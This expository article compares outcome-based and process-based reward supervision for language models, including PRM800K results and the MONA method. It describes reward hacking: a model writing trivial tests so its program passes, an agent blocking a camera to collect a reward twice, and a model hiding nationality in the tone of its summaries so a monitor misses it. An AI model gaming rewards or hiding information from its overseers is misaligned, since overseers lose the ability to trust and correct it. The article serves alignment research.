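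In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each problem, and learned to imitate those with correct answers. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model determined the final choice. The reward model had learned either from final answers or from human judgements of 9,856 steps.

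| Solutions the model learned to imitate | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own, with right answers | Reward model, final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human | Reward model, final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human | Reward model, human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
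| Its own, with the highest reward-model scores | Reward model, final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Imitating human solutions barely reduced final-answer error but led to far fewer reasoning errors. One solution from an outcome-trained model included the step that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day", and ended with the correct answer of 12 masks every two days. The rates of reasoning errors are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The reported rate of 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7 if one rater were enough.

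The last row shows that low trace error doesn't require human step labels. The reward model in that row was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time and with final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) later used the same effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for correctly judging whether a solution's final answer was right, and it became good at finding errors in individual steps. The effect may be weaker outside mathematics because, as Uesato and colleagues note, undesirable behaviour in other domains can more often lead to highly rated outcomes.

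*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder MATH dataset and collected far more step labels, released as PRM800K. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A reward model then chose one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems. It beat both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained model scored 72.9 per cent, the answer-trained model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

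The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions. Step labels again produced the better reward model, although this time the labels came from the large PRM instead of people. Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

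### Ranking solutions is not training on scores

That conclusion applies only to choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They also counted a choice as correct if its final answer was right, so the 78.2 per cent measures how well step judgements predict correct answers, not how sound the chosen reasoning was.

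Choosing among finished solutions limits the damage a judge's mistakes can do. Suppose a certain kind of nonsense always fools the judge, and the model writes it with probability $p$. The chance that it appears at least once among $N$ solutions is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \le Np.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 1,860, the nonsense can be selected on at most 0.19 per cent of problems. Training has no such limit, because each time the nonsense earns a high reward, the model becomes more likely to write it again, until it may appear in almost every solution. PRM scores have since caused several training runs to collapse in this way.

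Step rewards can also raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They computed the process reward without a learned judge, as the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long solutions.

| Training reward | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
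|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

With the process reward alone, solutions became long and sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. The paper's measurements show that these solutions were less valid than those from outcome training, although the abstract describes them as more valid. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so the 22 per cent represents about 10 solutions. The accuracy figures are more dependable because they come from all 1,319 test questions.

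### Rewarding foresight without optimising across steps

Even with better step scores, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn, because it gets credit for those rewards. This can happen even if each step looks acceptable. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* and propose to prevent it with *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA).

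In MONA, an overseer judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. The model learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_t$ that maximises this judgement plus any immediate reward:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[ r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

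In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the task. The program's main reward was the share of these tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting task, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

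MONA used the same rewards, but the test-writing step got no credit for the program's later success. The model kept writing varied tests. Its measured reward was lower than under ordinary reinforcement learning, as expected without optimisation across steps, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This pattern held across ten random seeds for each method. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the prompts told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

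Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may reduce performance much more. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied another of the original environments, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA agents with a perfect overseer never did, and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best learned overseer, Heath's agent never hacked the reward either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million originally, so the agent may just have needed more training.

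### Why MONA is not potential-based shaping

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. Both MONA and potential-based shaping can use forecasts of future success, but the forecasts cancel only in potential-based shaping. Suppose an overseer gives the programming task a 0.5 chance of success at the start, 0.8 after thorough tests and 0.3 after trivial ones. The program then passes 70 per cent of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. The table uses these invented figures, with no other rewards, to compare the credit each method gives the first step.

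| First step | Overseer's forecast | Later reward | Credit with shaping | Credit with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.3 |

With shaping, writing thorough tests earns an immediate +0.3, but the potential later falls from 0.8 to zero, which cancels that credit. Trivial tests therefore keep their original lead of 0.3. With MONA, later events don't affect the first step's credit, so they can't cancel the forecast, and the model learns to write thorough tests. MONA is meant to change which behaviour is best.

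Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true expected reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. Myopic training therefore need not reduce performance, but such approval would also bring back the hacking. In the example, this approval would give trivial tests a forecast of 1.0. MONA is safer only if the overseer's approval reflects what the overseer thinks is good rather than what will earn a high reward.

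An experiment with loan applications shows how easily this can fail. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it using only the summary. The labels it had to match depended on nationality, so leaking nationality increased the reward. MONA prevented the leak when another model rated the summary. But when approval depended on whether a frozen model's decision, made from the summary, matched the label, the model in training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries.

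Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards also give immediate credit for a forecast, but the answer checker determines whether their prover succeeds. These rewards could therefore encourage the kind of hacking that MONA is meant to prevent.

### Fooled overseers and lost ability

Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that the people and models that judge steps also make mistakes. MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that lists the expected output for each test. The model also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, as long as each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

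The written steps may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution. A judge could then approve every written step and still miss a factor that influenced the answer. In the loan experiment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used nationality in its decisions, yet a monitor that read its summaries found almost nothing to penalise.

Requiring steps that people understand may also limit what a model can do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Uesato and colleagues also cite chip design, where a developer can optimise a layout for power use and area without knowing why it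 works, whereas judging each design decision takes detailed expertise.

Supporters of process-based training have the partial answer that people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of, so a model can surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that MONA's policy does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do after each step.

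Farquhar and colleagues also point out that AlphaGo's move was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning completely. In an open-ended task, a strategy that nobody understands may earn a high reward because it is brilliant or because it exploits a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. They would give up some brilliant strategies to avoid the harmful ones, but only when the stakes are high enough. In early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time.

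### Which aim suits which task

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete way to evaluate results is available, and process feedback otherwise. An answer checker for mathematics is reliable but not complete, because it does not check the reasoning.

Developers should preserve outcome incentives for board games and computer-checked proofs. The final check covers everything that matters in these tasks, so changing the goal to suit a step judge can only add errors, and developers have little reason to reject strategies that people don't understand.

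For mathematics problems with short answers, the right training goal depends on who will use the solutions. If only the answer matters, preserving outcome incentives is sensible, provided the training problems don't reward memorised answers. A student or scientist who will rely on the reasoning also needs it to be sound. The developer can then reward sound reasoning too, for example by scoring complete solutions as Mang and colleagues did, and use potential-based shaping to guide the model towards this broader goal, because the shaping theorem works for any reward, not just a check of the final answer. The model could still exploit mistakes in the scoring of its reasoning, so the developer would need to keep checking answers and have people inspect some solutions.

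Preserving outcome incentives is least suitable for agents that can influence their own evaluation. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Step rewards that preserve outcome incentives would preserve this one too. The simplest remedy is to base the outcome reward on a measure that the agent cannot influence, such as a hidden set of thorough tests. If the developer cannot find such a measure and undetected failures would be serious, MONA's lower measured performance is probably worth accepting.

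For forecasts decades ahead and most policy advice, no outcome will arrive in time to train on. Developers then have to rely on judgements of the reasoning, and the practical problem is making those judgements harder to game.
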